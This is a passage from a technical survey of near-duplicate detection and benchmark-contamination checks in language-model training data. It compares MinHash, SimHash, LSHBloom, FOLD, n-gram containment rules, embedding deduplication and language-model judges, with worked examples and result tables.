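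That last figure is less impressive than it looks. A small sample contains few duplicates because a document's copies are usually outside the sample. In the 1% sample, fewer than one document in a hundred was a duplicate. If the 100,000 documents were also a random sample, only 1% or 2% would have been duplicates, and a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 98% or 99%.

The clusters are a harder test, and NeMo-Curator reproduced 71.9% of them exactly. Clusters that both programs found had a median similarity of 0.79, while those that only one found had a median of 0.62. Disagreement is expected at 0.62, where the formula gives a pair a 27% chance of becoming a candidate. Some of the disagreement may also be because NeMo-Curator used runs of 30 characters instead of five words, so the two programs measured similarity slightly differently.

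A developer's choice of software will therefore barely affect benchmark leakage from lightly edited long pages. But chance partly determines which copies of a short question survive deduplication when they differ by an edit or two.

### SimHash

SimHash, which Moses Charikar proposed in 2002, compresses a text into a single number, often 64 bits long. The program hashes each n-gram to 64 bits. For each of the 64 positions, it counts how many n-grams have a 1 there and how many have a 0, and keeps the more common value. Changing a few n-grams alters only the positions where the count was close, so similar texts get numbers that differ in only a few bits, whereas an ordinary hash would give them unrelated numbers.

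SimHash compares two texts by counting the bits that differ between their 64-bit fingerprints. With 5-grams, we expect T and B to differ in about 14 bits and T and D in about 24, compared with 32 for unrelated texts. A strict limit, such as three bits, would miss B. SimHash needs only 8 bytes per document, compared with 448 bytes for a signature of 112 hashes, but its estimate of similarity is coarse, especially for short texts.

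### LSHBloom

At large scale, the main bottleneck in LSH is storing and searching the buckets. LSHBloom, developed by Khan and colleagues, replaces them with Bloom filters, one for each band. For each document, it combines the hashes in each band into a single number and looks that number up in the band's filter. If any band's number is already in its filter, LSHBloom flags the document as a duplicate.

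Each filter has a small false-positive rate p, and an error in any of the b filters is enough to flag a document, so the combined false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − p)^b. The developers set this combined rate to one in ten billion in the large-scale test.

Khan and colleagues measured accuracy on collections of 50,000 scientific documents, in which they had created duplicates by extracting text from the same paper with different software or by cutting papers short. LSHBloom and ordinary MinHash LSH had almost identical recall, between 0.7 and 0.9 depending on the proportion of duplicates in the collection. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differed by less than 1%. Methods that compare whole paragraphs did much worse, because different PDF extraction programs rarely produce identical paragraphs from the same paper.

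On 39 million academic papers, LSHBloom took 3 hours and used 11 gigabytes of disk space, while ordinary MinHash LSH took over 37 hours and used more than 200 gigabytes. LSHBloom uses less space because of its Bloom filters, but its speed may be due more to how the programs were written. Khan and colleagues report that rewriting one of LSHBloom's functions in a faster language made the whole program 11 times faster, and they compared it with an existing Python MinHash library.

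The Bloom filters in LSHBloom record that a band has occurred before but not which document it came from. LSHBloom therefore can't compare the two texts to check their true similarity, and nobody can later look up why it removed a document.

### FOLD

FOLD (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) is a system for corpora that keep growing. In ordinary LSH, the buckets fill up as the corpus grows, so each new document needs more comparisons. FOLD replaces the buckets with a graph that links each document to similar ones. To check a new document, the program starts somewhere in the graph and keeps moving to more similar neighbours, examining no more than a fixed number. It adds the document only if none of the closest ones it finds has a similarity of 0.7 or more.

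Ordinary signatures work poorly in this search because most documents have little in common with the new one. Many neighbours get exactly the same low score, so the program has no basis for choosing among them. FOLD converts the 112 hashes into a row of 4,096 bits. It divides each hash by 4,096 and sets the bit numbered by the remainder to 1. The program then computes the Jaccard similarity of the two documents' rows. Different hashes occasionally set the same bit, and these collisions break the ties. In one test, Bore and colleagues searched for documents they had just added. FOLD found the document itself 98.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a graph with ordinary signatures.

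With 30 million documents, FOLD's recall was between 0.94 and 0.97 on four corpora. This recall was measured against the duplicates found by an LSH pipeline from IBM, which misses some itself. Bore and colleagues compared every pair of signatures for 3 million Common Crawl pages, which took five days. The IBM pipeline found 92% of the same duplicates in two hours. If it also found 92% at 30 million documents, FOLD's recall of 0.97 on Common Crawl would mean that FOLD found about 89% of all near-duplicates, plus any it found that the IBM pipeline missed.

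FOLD's speed stayed fairly constant as the corpus grew, at 220 to 551 documents per second for 30 million documents. The IBM pipeline slowed from 7,823 documents per second to 139 on the One Billion Word benchmark. Bore and colleagues did not test LSHBloom, which processed about 3,600 papers per second on a machine with the same number of processor cores. The corpora and settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but FOLD's advantage over LSHBloom is probably that it identifies the matching document, not that it is faster.

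### Tests against human labels

Measuring recall properly requires finding every duplicate in a collection by hand, which is impossible for a web corpus. Silcock and colleagues avoided this problem by using old newspapers. Local papers in the United States reprinted agency stories within a day or so, so labellers only had to compare articles from about the same date. Their dataset, NEWS-COPY, contains 27,210 front-page articles from 1920 to 1977 and 122,876 duplicate pairs. Two articles count as duplicates if they come from the same original story, however much an editor cut them or a scanner garbled them, but an updated story counts as a different one.

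Silcock and colleagues scored each method with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well its groups match the labellers' groups. Perfect agreement scores 100 and random grouping scores about 0.

| Method | All test articles | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash LSH | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| True Jaccard similarity of all pairs | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Embeddings from a neural network trained on labelled duplicates | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
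| The same, with a second network checking the closest pairs | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

The MinHash test used only 10 hashes, far fewer than the pipelines above, but computing the true Jaccard similarity for every pair raised its low score by only 1.3 points. Most of the error must therefore come from relying on shared wording, which longer signatures would not fix. The average duplicate pair in the test set had a 5-gram similarity of 0.23, about the same as T and D. Any threshold low enough to catch such pairs will also catch articles that merely quote the same speech.

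Scanning errors account for much of MinHash's shortfall. On the 1974 articles, which have cleaner text, the gap between MinHash and the first neural method shrinks from 28 points to 10. Correcting the spelling first raised the overall score of true Jaccard similarity from 75.0 to 81.1. Web text has fewer such errors, so the 1974 results are probably the better guide to it. One neural method, an existing embedding model that Silcock and colleagues had not trained on duplicates, scored 70.0, below MinHash.

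Without community detection, chains lowered MinHash's score on the test from 73.7 to 67.7. The first neural method scored the same with or without community detection, presumably because it made fewer false matches.

The number of false matches grows with the size of the corpus. Silcock and colleagues ran MinHash and a neural method on 10 million newspaper articles. MinHash took under 4 hours and the neural method almost 12. MinHash put the average reprinted article in a group of 11.6, nearly twice the 6.3 in the labelled data, while the neural method's groups averaged 6.4. The MinHash settings were very loose, with 15 bands of 2 hashes each. By the banding formula, a pair with a similarity of just 0.1 would match 14% of the time.

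Strict settings can miss most duplicates, as they did when Silcock and colleagues searched for benchmark leakage between the news corpus RealNews and ReCoRD, a reading test built from news articles. They ran MinHash with 10-grams and a threshold of 0.8, and it found 2 duplicates among 7,132 texts. The neural method found 519, and only 3% of those they checked by hand were wrong. A single changed word can break ten 10-gram matches, so a looser MinHash search would surely have found more than 2. But the loose settings that worked on NEWS-COPY had flagged 40 times as many pairs in RealNews as the neural method did, and many of them were false.

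## Searching training data for benchmark items by word overlap

MinHash rarely finds a benchmark question inside a longer page, because the rest of the page lowers the Jaccard similarity. If T appears in a 2,000-word page, the similarity is 22/1,996, or about 0.01. The page could have at most five words besides T and still reach the common threshold of 0.8.

Containment avoids this problem because it divides by the number of n-grams in the benchmark item alone:

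containment of T in the page = |T ∩ page| / |T|

Here the containment of T in the page is 22/22 = 1, however long the page is. The order matters, because the containment of the page in T is only 0.01.

### Early rules

Developers first used word overlap mainly to measure leakage in models they had already trained. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of their rules. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI lower-cased the texts, removed punctuation, and counted a benchmark item as contaminated if it shared even one n-gram (a sequence of n words) with the training data, where n ranged from 8 to 13 depending on the benchmark. This rule flagged about nine in ten items in DROP, a reading comprehension test. A match in the passage was enough, even if the question and answer were new.

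For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI instead picked three random 50-character strings from each item and looked for them in the training data. Without spaces and punctuation, T has 101 characters, so there are 52 possible strings. Version B drops the "u" from "neighbours", so only the 22 strings that end before that letter still match. Three random picks would find B about four times in five, so a second run could give a different result. The rule would never flag D, which has no unchanged run of 50 characters.

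Other developers measured how much of an item matched. For PaLM, Google flagged an item when more than 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta calculated the share of an item's tokens that lay inside matching passages, allowing up to four mismatched tokens in a passage.

### How a current search works

The Allen Institute for AI wrote a program called decon for *Olmo 3*, and the developers of *K2-Horizon* used it too, with some changes. It works in five steps:

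1. Index the benchmark. The program splits each item into a question, an answer and, for reading tests, a passage. It then builds an inverted index, which is a table that lists, for each n-gram, the items that contain it. Benchmarks are small enough for this table to fit in memory.
2. Scan the training data. The program looks up n-grams at regular intervals instead of checking every one. If it checks every fifth 5-gram, any shared run of nine words is certain to include one that it checks. Nearly all lookups find nothing.
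3. Extend each match. From the first shared n-gram, the program moves left and right through the training document and records which of the item's n-grams it finds. It gives up on an item after 11 misses. Changing one word spoils at most five 5-grams, so the program can usually continue past a small edit.
4. Score the match.
5. Remove the document if the score is high enough.

Some n-grams are so common in benchmarks that they rarely lead to a real match. When the program finds one of these, it moves forward one token at a time and extends the match only if it finds a rarer shared n-gram before the overlap ends.

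The score for the question is a weighted form of containment:

O = (total weight of the item's n-grams found in the document) / (total weight of all the item's n-grams)

The weight is the inverse document frequency, which is higher for rarer n-grams. It is usually the logarithm of the total number of items divided by the number that contain the n-gram. In a collection of 1,000 items, an n-gram has a weight of 6.9 if it occurs in one item and 2.3 if it occurs in 100. A stock phrase such as "how many does she have" therefore adds little to the score.

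The program then combines the scores for the parts of the item. If the item has a question and an answer, the question has a weight of 0.75 and the answer 0.25. If it also has a passage, the weights are 0.7 for the question, 0.2 for the answer and 0.1 for the passage. When a question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, some of its weight moves to the other parts. Short items lose part of their score unless they match perfectly, since a short overlap is more likely to be a coincidence.

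The passage has so little weight because its presence in training data is weak evidence of leakage. Benchmark passages often come from public sources, so the training data may contain the original article but not the question. An early version of decon handled DROP incorrectly because DROP's items are short questions about long passages, so the developers made it score the parts separately. They also made it match multiple-choice items on the full text of the answer, because a letter such as "B" could match almost anything.

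*Olmo 3* focused the search on the later stages of training, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end. Much of what it found was easy to recognise, because some datasets contained complete validation or test sets with the benchmark's own wording placed in a template. One source was Flan, a large collection of existing datasets put into templates as tasks. Flan and similar sources contained more than 60,000 DROP training examples.

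### What the search in *K2-Horizon* found

*K2-Horizon* raised n for questions from decon's default of 5 tokens to 8, so that a match would need a longer overlap. It deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, rather than just the matching text, and logged each deletion.

The highest share of contaminated documents in any dataset was 0.026%, and the share was at most 0.01% in 35 of the 37 datasets with any match. The developers deleted 88,625 documents, containing 197,149 matches, from the 30 datasets for which removal was complete. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the matches.

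Much of a benchmark can leak even when the match rate per document is low. The 5,218 matches with GSM8K average about four for each of its 1,319 test questions, though some questions may account for many of the matches.

The developers searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Tests of the models on the other benchmarks could therefore include questions that were in the training data. The search found no matches with the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, or with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

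About 87% of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, which the developers describe as near-exact copies. Perhaps most leaked items really are near-exact copies, but the scoring rule would also give this result by missing most edited ones. We can check this with version B, counting words as tokens and giving all n-grams the same weight. T has 19 8-grams, so by decon's formulas its question has a weight of 0.73 and its answer 0.27. B shares 11 of the 19. If the answer "12" follows it, the score is

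0.73 × 11/19 + 0.27 = 0.69,

before any reduction for its short length. The search would therefore keep a copy of T, complete with its answer, because of one missing letter. It would also keep a page that quotes T exactly but leaves out the answer, which scores 0.73. It would miss paraphrases and translations altogether.

### The rule for Beam

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which the AI company Reflection uses for its model Beam. Reflection removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct token 13-grams of any benchmark or validation item. The company chose these settings after testing precision and recall, but the report doesn't include the results.

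B contains 6 of T's 14 13-grams, or 43%, so this rule would remove it. The position of the edit matters, though, because a word near the middle of a short question is in nearly all of its 13-grams. Changing "market" to "bazaar" would leave only one shared 13-gram, or 7%, and the copy would stay in the training data. The copy would also stay if the edit changed any of the other seven words in "30 at the market and gives 6 to" instead.

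A single containment threshold also works poorly for reading tests. If Reflection counts the passage as part of the item, an ordinary copy of the source article could contain well over 30% of the item's 13-grams. The rule would then remove the article even if the question had never leaked.

### Choosing n

The next table shows the results of applying five rules to the four versions of T, counting each word as a token and assuming that the correct answer follows each question.

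| Rule | A (exact) | B (one letter missing) | C (paraphrase) | D (new numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram | Flagged (14 of 14) | Flagged (6 of 14) | Missed (0) | Not flagged (0) |
| Any shared 8-gram | Flagged (19 of 19) | Flagged (11 of 19) | Missed (0) | Flagged (3 of 19) |
| More than 70% of 8-grams (PaLM) | Flagged (100%) | Missed (58%) | Missed (0%) | Not flagged (16%) |
| At least 30% of 13-grams (Beam) | Flagged (100%) | Flagged (43%) | Missed (0%) | Not flagged (0%) |
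| decon score of 0.85 with 8-grams (*K2-Horizon*) | Flagged (1.00) | Missed (0.69) | Missed (no match) | Not flagged (0.12) |

If any shared n-gram counts as a match, a smaller n can find copies with more edits. Changing one word of a 26-word question leaves an unbroken run of at least 13 words, so a 13-gram rule will find any copy with a single substitution. Changing two words leaves a run of at least 8, so an 8-gram rule will find any such copy, but a 13-gram rule may miss it.

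A small n also flags different questions. D and T share the ten words "to her neighbours how many rolls does she have left", and therefore three 8-grams. A developer who counts training on changed instances as leakage might want to remove D. But the 8-gram rule would also flag a question about a florist that happened to end with the same words.

Requiring a larger share of the n-grams to match solves this problem, but the search then misses B. Changing n can't help with C, whose longest run in common with T is two words.

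### Testing the rules against model scores

Singh and colleagues developed ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method) to compare such rules. They assume that a good rule flags the items on which leakage helped the model. For each rule, they compute the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items the rule doesn't flag.

Suppose a rule flags 200 of 1,000 questions. The model answers 80% of the flagged questions correctly and 60% of the others, so its overall score is 64% and the estimated gain is 4 points. If the rule had flagged questions at random, the two groups would have had similar scores and the gain would have been close to zero.

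Singh and colleagues applied this method to 13 benchmarks and seven models, and searched each model's own training corpus. Four of the models were from Meta's first Llama series, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three were from the open Pythia series, with 1.4 to 12 billion. They compared four ways of scoring an item:

- the share of its n-grams that appear in the corpus
- the share of its tokens that lie inside a matching n-gram
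- the same share of tokens, with some mismatches allowed within a match
- the share of its tokens that lie in the single longest match.

The longest match worked best, giving a statistically significant gain for 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other scores. It was also the only score to show a significant gain on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) or MBPP (short programming tasks). This is probably because the other scores add up matches from unrelated documents. A word problem that hasn't leaked can still consist largely of phrases like "to make every square inch of the", each found on a different page.

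The estimated gains were large for some benchmarks. For the largest Llama model, they were 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Many developers had reported that leakage made almost no difference, which Singh and colleagues attribute to rules that missed too many leaked items or flagged too many clean ones.

One cause of missed items was a large n. The team tried values of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens, and on nearly every benchmark, searches with values above 8 missed items that appeared to raise the score. On PIQA, 68% of the questions had some match with n = 8, but only 34% did with n = 10. Including the extra questions flagged with n = 8 also increased the estimated gain. Ignoring n-grams that occurred only once in the corpus had a similar effect, which suggests that even a single copy can matter.

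Raising the number of mismatched tokens allowed within a match from zero to five changed the scores but left the items in nearly the same order. The method could only skip over replaced tokens, so an added or missing word still ended the match.

This is good evidence against relying on 13-grams alone, but it doesn't establish that 8 is the best value. The team tested nothing smaller, and decon's default is 5. The evidence is also correlational. Questions made of common phrases may match more often and also be easier, which would produce an apparent gain without leakage. PIQA is a particularly doubtful example because the test compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. As Singh and colleagues note, any familiar phrase in the correct answer could raise its probability.

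The method for choosing the cut-off may exaggerate the gains too. For each model and benchmark, the team tried many cut-offs and kept the one with the largest gain relative to its standard error. Even if a rule's scores were noise, the best of many cut-offs would tend to show some gain, so the team also plotted the gain at every cut-off, which makes an isolated peak easier to spot.

ConTAM can also wrongly dismiss real matches, because it treats a match with no gain in score as a false positive. *Olmo 3* reports that all of GSM8K was in the model's training data, but that including it did not improve the model's score. A rule that correctly flagged those questions would have looked useless by ConTAM's standard.

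The best cut-offs in this study were much lower than those developers use for removal. For MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, an item counted as contaminated once its longest match covered roughly a tenth of its tokens. For one GSM8K question about 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles, the longest match was little more than "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models answered it correctly and the two smaller ones didn't.

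A cut-off this low is reasonable for measuring leakage but not for removing training documents. A false match during measurement only moves one question out of the clean group, but a phrase of four or five words could match a very large number of training documents, and removal would delete them all.

### Comparing clean and contaminated questions

Developers often use a similar comparison to argue that leakage has not inflated their own results. In *HRM-Text*, for example, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion distinct tokens of instructions and responses, then searched that data for the questions in eight benchmarks.

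For each question, they calculated the share of its tokens that lay inside a matching n-gram, using n = 13 and n = 20. They split all the questions once at 20% and again at 80%, which gave four overlapping groups. They counted leakage as significant only if the model's score on each of the four groups differed from its overall score by more than two standard errors.

Only DROP met this standard, and only with n = 13. The model's overall score on it was 82.3.

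| Group | Share of tokens in matches | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Under 20% | 5,904 | 81.1 |
| Not clean | 20% or more | 3,632 | 84.2 |
| Not dirty | Under 80% | 6,576 | 80.8 |
| Dirty | 80% or more | 2,960 | 85.5 |

The estimated gain is only 1.2 points, the difference between the overall score and the score on clean questions. Nearly a third of the questions were dirty, and on average 97.5% of their tokens were in matches. If Wang and colleagues included the passages in the search, some matches may be copies of the passage without the question. But the training data included Flan, in which *Olmo 3*'s developers had found DROP questions, so many of the matches could be real leaks.

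Wang and colleagues conclude that exposure to test questions is unlikely to explain their model's performance. The DROP scores partly support this, because the model did nearly as well on the clean questions as overall. The other seven benchmarks showed no significant result, but this is much weaker evidence because the test can't detect leakage that affects only a few questions.

The model scored 84.5% on GSM8K, for example. Suppose that 66 of the 1,319 questions were dirty, the rest were clean, and the model answered all 66 correctly because it had memorised them. Its score on the clean questions would be 83.7%. That is 0.8 points below the overall score, or about 0.8 standard errors, so the leakage would not be significant under the test.

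Another problem is that the clean group contains every duplicate the search missed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions have leaked, and a model answers 90% of those correctly but only 60% of the others. Its overall score is 69%. If the search finds all 300, the score on the clean group is 60%, and the estimated gain of 9 points is correct. If it finds only 100, the other 200 leaked questions stay in the clean group and raise its score to 67%. The estimated gain falls to about 2 points, although the model and training data are the same.

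Questions flagged by mistake distort the comparison less. If they are about as hard as the rest, removing them makes the clean group's score less precise but doesn't bias it. A loose rule is therefore safer for this comparison, provided it doesn't mainly flag easy questions. Match lengths of 13 and 20 tokens are poor choices by that standard. A question with fewer than 13 tokens has no 13-grams, so it always counts as clean, even if the training data contains an exact copy.

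Paraphrases and translations also end up in the clean group, whatever the value of n. Spiesberger and colleagues found in some of their experiments that what a model learns from leaked questions can help it answer others in the same benchmark. The score on the clean group could therefore be too high even if the search found every leaked question.

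## Finding paraphrases with embeddings and language-model judges

Version C shares no three-word sequence with T, so a search for matching wording can't find it. A search can compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity:

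cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Changing a few numbers in a question barely changes its topic or structure, so its embedding usually stays almost the same. D is therefore probably closer to T than C is, which is the same wrong order that word overlap gives.

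### Semantic deduplication within a corpus

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, use embeddings to remove duplicates from a corpus in four steps:

1. Embed every document. For text, the team ran each document through a language model with 125 million parameters and kept the numbers that its last layer computed for the final token.
2. Divide the embeddings into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. For C4, k was 11,000.
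3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. Treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates, and keep one document from each group.

With clusters of equal size, this takes about n²/k comparisons for n documents instead of n². On a collection of 440 million images, clustering reduced the number from 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹². However, the program never compares two duplicates that end up in different clusters. More clusters make the search faster but separate more duplicates.

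Abbas and colleagues chose the threshold to reach a target corpus size, by trying two values on a tenth of the clusters and interpolating between them. The same pair of pages can therefore count as duplicates when the target is 60% of the original corpus but not when it is 80%.

At strict thresholds, the method removed mainly templated text from C4 that differed only in a few words, such as a name or a place. At looser thresholds, it also removed separately written adverts for Nike shoes. Despite the method's name, much of what it removes is near-duplicates, changed instances and texts on the same topic. In a maths corpus, it would probably remove D before C.

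In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) applied SemDeDup to web pages that had already been through MinHash, and still found dense clusters of templated pages. Their method keeps 75% of the documents after SemDeDup, clusters these again, and discards those closest to the new cluster centres, leaving a quarter of the original documents in the main setting. The second clustering matters because thousands of copies of one template can pull a cluster centre towards themselves, which leaves fewer clusters for real topics. The final step discards typical documents whether or not they have a duplicate, so it isn't deduplication.

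Semantic deduplication is now a standard option. NVIDIA includes it in NeMo-Curator, where it requires a GPU. The web-text pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) runs it after n-gram deduplication. Some of the remaining clusters held hundreds of thousands of documents, and up to 99.96% of a cluster could be duplicates. But a fixed similarity cut-off, such as 0.95, removed too many useful technical documents near the boundary, so the pipeline uses a weighted vote for similarities from 0.90 to 1.

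### Cosine thresholds as a test for leakage

The same comparison works between training data and test data. Tirumala and colleagues looked up the nearest training document for each text in their validation sets. Validation texts from web crawls were closest to the training data, and the closest texts were also the easiest for the model to predict. They therefore questioned whether those validation sets still measured generalisation.

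Some developers use a cosine threshold alone to decide what to remove. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to check factual claims. After a MinHash search, they removed any training claim with a similarity of at least 0.70 to one they had already kept, or at least 0.90 to a held-out claim. They set the lower threshold to keep the training set varied, but the combination is a poor defence against leakage, because a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.80 to a held-out claim would be kept even though the same similarity to another training claim would get it removed.

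No single similarity threshold suits every subject. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, plotted the similarities between different MMLU questions in the same subject. Abstract algebra questions all resemble one another, so a threshold of 0.4 produces many false matches there. Raising it to 0.8 fixes this but makes the search miss paraphrased sociology questions.

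Specialised subjects have the same problem as algebra. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched public training datasets for cybersecurity benchmarks. In Tülu 3, a widely used collection, embedding similarity alone flagged 28% of the questions in CyberMetric-500. Checking the matches with a language model reduced the figure to 0.6%. In another dataset, Alpaca, the figure fell from 33.2% to 2.2%. The team suggests that embedding models rate texts as similar when they share technical vocabulary but not content, and that the models were trained on too little cybersecurity text to make fine distinctions.

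### Retrieving candidates and judging each pair

Yang and colleagues proposed an early version of the method that most later work uses. For each benchmark item, an embedding search retrieves the k most similar training texts. A strong language model, the judge, then checks whether each text is a rephrased version of the item. The search can use a loose similarity standard because the judge will reject the false matches, and the judge reads only k texts per item instead of the whole corpus.

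The test used three MMLU subjects, with 200 question pairs for each comparison. Half paired an original question with its paraphrase or Chinese translation, and the other half were random pairs. The table shows F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1.

| Method | Algebra, English | Sociology, English | US history, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, Chinese | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
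| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, standard model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |
| Judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

The zeros in the first row are weak evidence of how n-gram searches perform in practice, because the team's procedure for writing paraphrases rejected any that a detector such as n-gram overlap could catch. The embedding scores are a fairer result, and they show that a fixed threshold (0.5 here) works unpredictably. The multilingual model did well everywhere except on English paraphrases of history questions. Only the judge scored above 0.9 throughout, but random pairs are easy to reject, and the test included no deliberately hard cases like T and D.

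Yang and colleagues then searched real datasets with GPT-4 as the judge. In a sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, they reported rephrased versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems. They reported 21 in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by another language model. For MATH's 5,000 test problems, they reported 769 matches in MathInstruct, a collection of maths problems, and 79 in MATH's own training portion. One test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and its match in the training portion is to find how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

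For at least some of these searches, k was 1, so the judge saw only the nearest text, which can miss many duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, 28.4% of the problems had one as their nearest match, but 75.9% had one among their 100 nearest matches in at least one dataset.

A judge shouldn't replace exact matching. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested their search on Primus-Reasoning, a dataset built from the CTIBench benchmarks. For one of these benchmarks, exact matching flagged 83.1% of the questions, but only 74.9% passed both the embedding search and the language-model check. Either the judge rejected some exact copies, or it received only some of the matches. Running exact matching as well would have recovered the missed copies in either case.

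### Comparing removal policies against human labels

Xin's audit of sixteen maths collections measures how well such methods work as rules for removing data. Its 1.67 million training items and 1,949 benchmark questions make about 3.3 billion possible pairs. Exact matching, word overlap and an embedding search with a minimum similarity of 0.80 reduced these to 21,796 candidate pairs.

Xin then compared eight policies. The exact policy removes items whose text matches after clean-up. The lexical policy also removes items that contain at least half of a benchmark question's 13-grams or have an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. Version B contains 43% of T's 13-grams, which is below the first threshold. Five more policies remove everything the lexical policy removes, plus any item above a given cosine similarity.

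The judge-based policy starts from exact matches and adds pairs that a language model had labelled as the same problem, or as a training problem that includes the benchmark question. For candidates the model had not judged, the policy requires either very high word overlap or a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 together with the same final answer. The same-answer requirement would exclude D, whose answer is 13.

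Two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing scores or policy decisions. They agreed on 89.4%, and a further review settled the rest. Xin held out 146 of the pairs, drawn from three collections and a set of benchmark questions that didn't appear in the other 448. The precision and recall figures below are for the held-out pairs, each weighted by the number of similar candidates it represents. The last column comes from a separate review of 80 training items.

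| Policy | Precision | Candidate-frame recall | Items removed from all collections | Wrong removals in the item review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 7% | 82 | None removed |
| Lexical | 70% | 30% | 1,021 | 1 of 4 |
| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 | 52 of 59 |
| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.85 | 28% | 97% | 7,701 | 19 of 25 |
| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 | 3 of 7 |
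| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 | 1 of 5 |
| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.98 | 70% | 30% | 1,106 | 1 of 4 |
| Judge-based | 98% | 98% | 1,314 | 0 of 6 |

Candidate-frame recall is the number of true matches a policy flags divided by the number of true matches among the candidates, so it ignores any match that never became a candidate. Suppose a collection contains 100 leaked questions, the search returns 60 of them as candidates, and the policy flags 59. Candidate-frame recall is 98%, but the policy has found only 59% of the leaks. If C's cosine similarity to T were 0.78, C would never become a candidate, and missing it would not change any figure in the table.

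The item review assesses whether each removal was justified, while the pair review assesses individual matches. A training problem can resemble several benchmark questions, so one false match doesn't prove that removing the problem was a mistake. Xin took five items from each collection, had reviewers check all of each item's candidate matches, and counted a removal as wrong only if every match was false. Of the 59 removals at a threshold of 0.80, 52 were wrong, five were right and two remained uncertain.

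These samples are small. The judge-based policy removed six of the 80 items, of which five were right and one was uncertain. Even if a quarter of its removals were wrong, five clear cases would all be right about 24% of the time. Its 98% precision is also uncertain. If every pair that the reviewers marked as uncertain counts as an error, precision falls to 94% on the held-out pairs and 81% on the other, larger group.

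Still, the judge-based policy did much better than any cosine threshold, and it did similarly well on the held-out pairs and the others when uncertain pairs were left out. The lexical policy's precision was 70% on the held-out pairs but only 18% on the others. Changed instances probably explain some of this gap, since they share much of their wording with a benchmark question and some collections may contain many more of them.

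Xin also reports that no cosine threshold reached the preset target of 90% precision on the larger group. This is weaker evidence against high thresholds than it seems, because each cosine policy includes all the lexical policy's removals, and those alone contributed false matches with a total weight of 285. By my calculation from the published rates, the true matches in that group have a total weight of about 235. Even a perfect embedding search would therefore have reached a precision of only 235/520, or 45%. At a threshold of 0.98, the embeddings added no false matches in either group.

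The evidence against low thresholds is much stronger. At a threshold of 0.80, the weight of false matches in the larger group rose from 285 to more than 4,300. The problems lost this way are those most similar to the benchmark, which may be some of the most useful for training. A developer might still accept this loss, since the policy removes less than 1% of the data and misses almost none of the known matches.

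### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the two-stage method to a much larger and more varied corpus. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3 and all the data from three later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They split the text into chunks and kept those with 50 to 2,048 tokens. T has about 30 tokens, so they would have discarded a chunk containing only T.

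They searched for four benchmarks: CodeForces, MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR (a set of long murder mysteries). For each CodeForces and MBPP problem, they took the 0.1% of chunks in each of five datasets that had the highest cosine similarity to the problem. A language model judged 100 of these chunks per dataset, either the nearest or a random selection, and a stronger model checked the pairs that the first model flagged.

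Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. For MuSR, the highest similarity was only about 0.4, and a manual check found no duplicates.

The same search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's test set. Among puzzles on grids of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was about 70% or more. An n-gram search could have found these copies too, so the developers probably missed them because of which datasets and benchmarks they checked, and wouldn't have needed a more sensitive method to find them.

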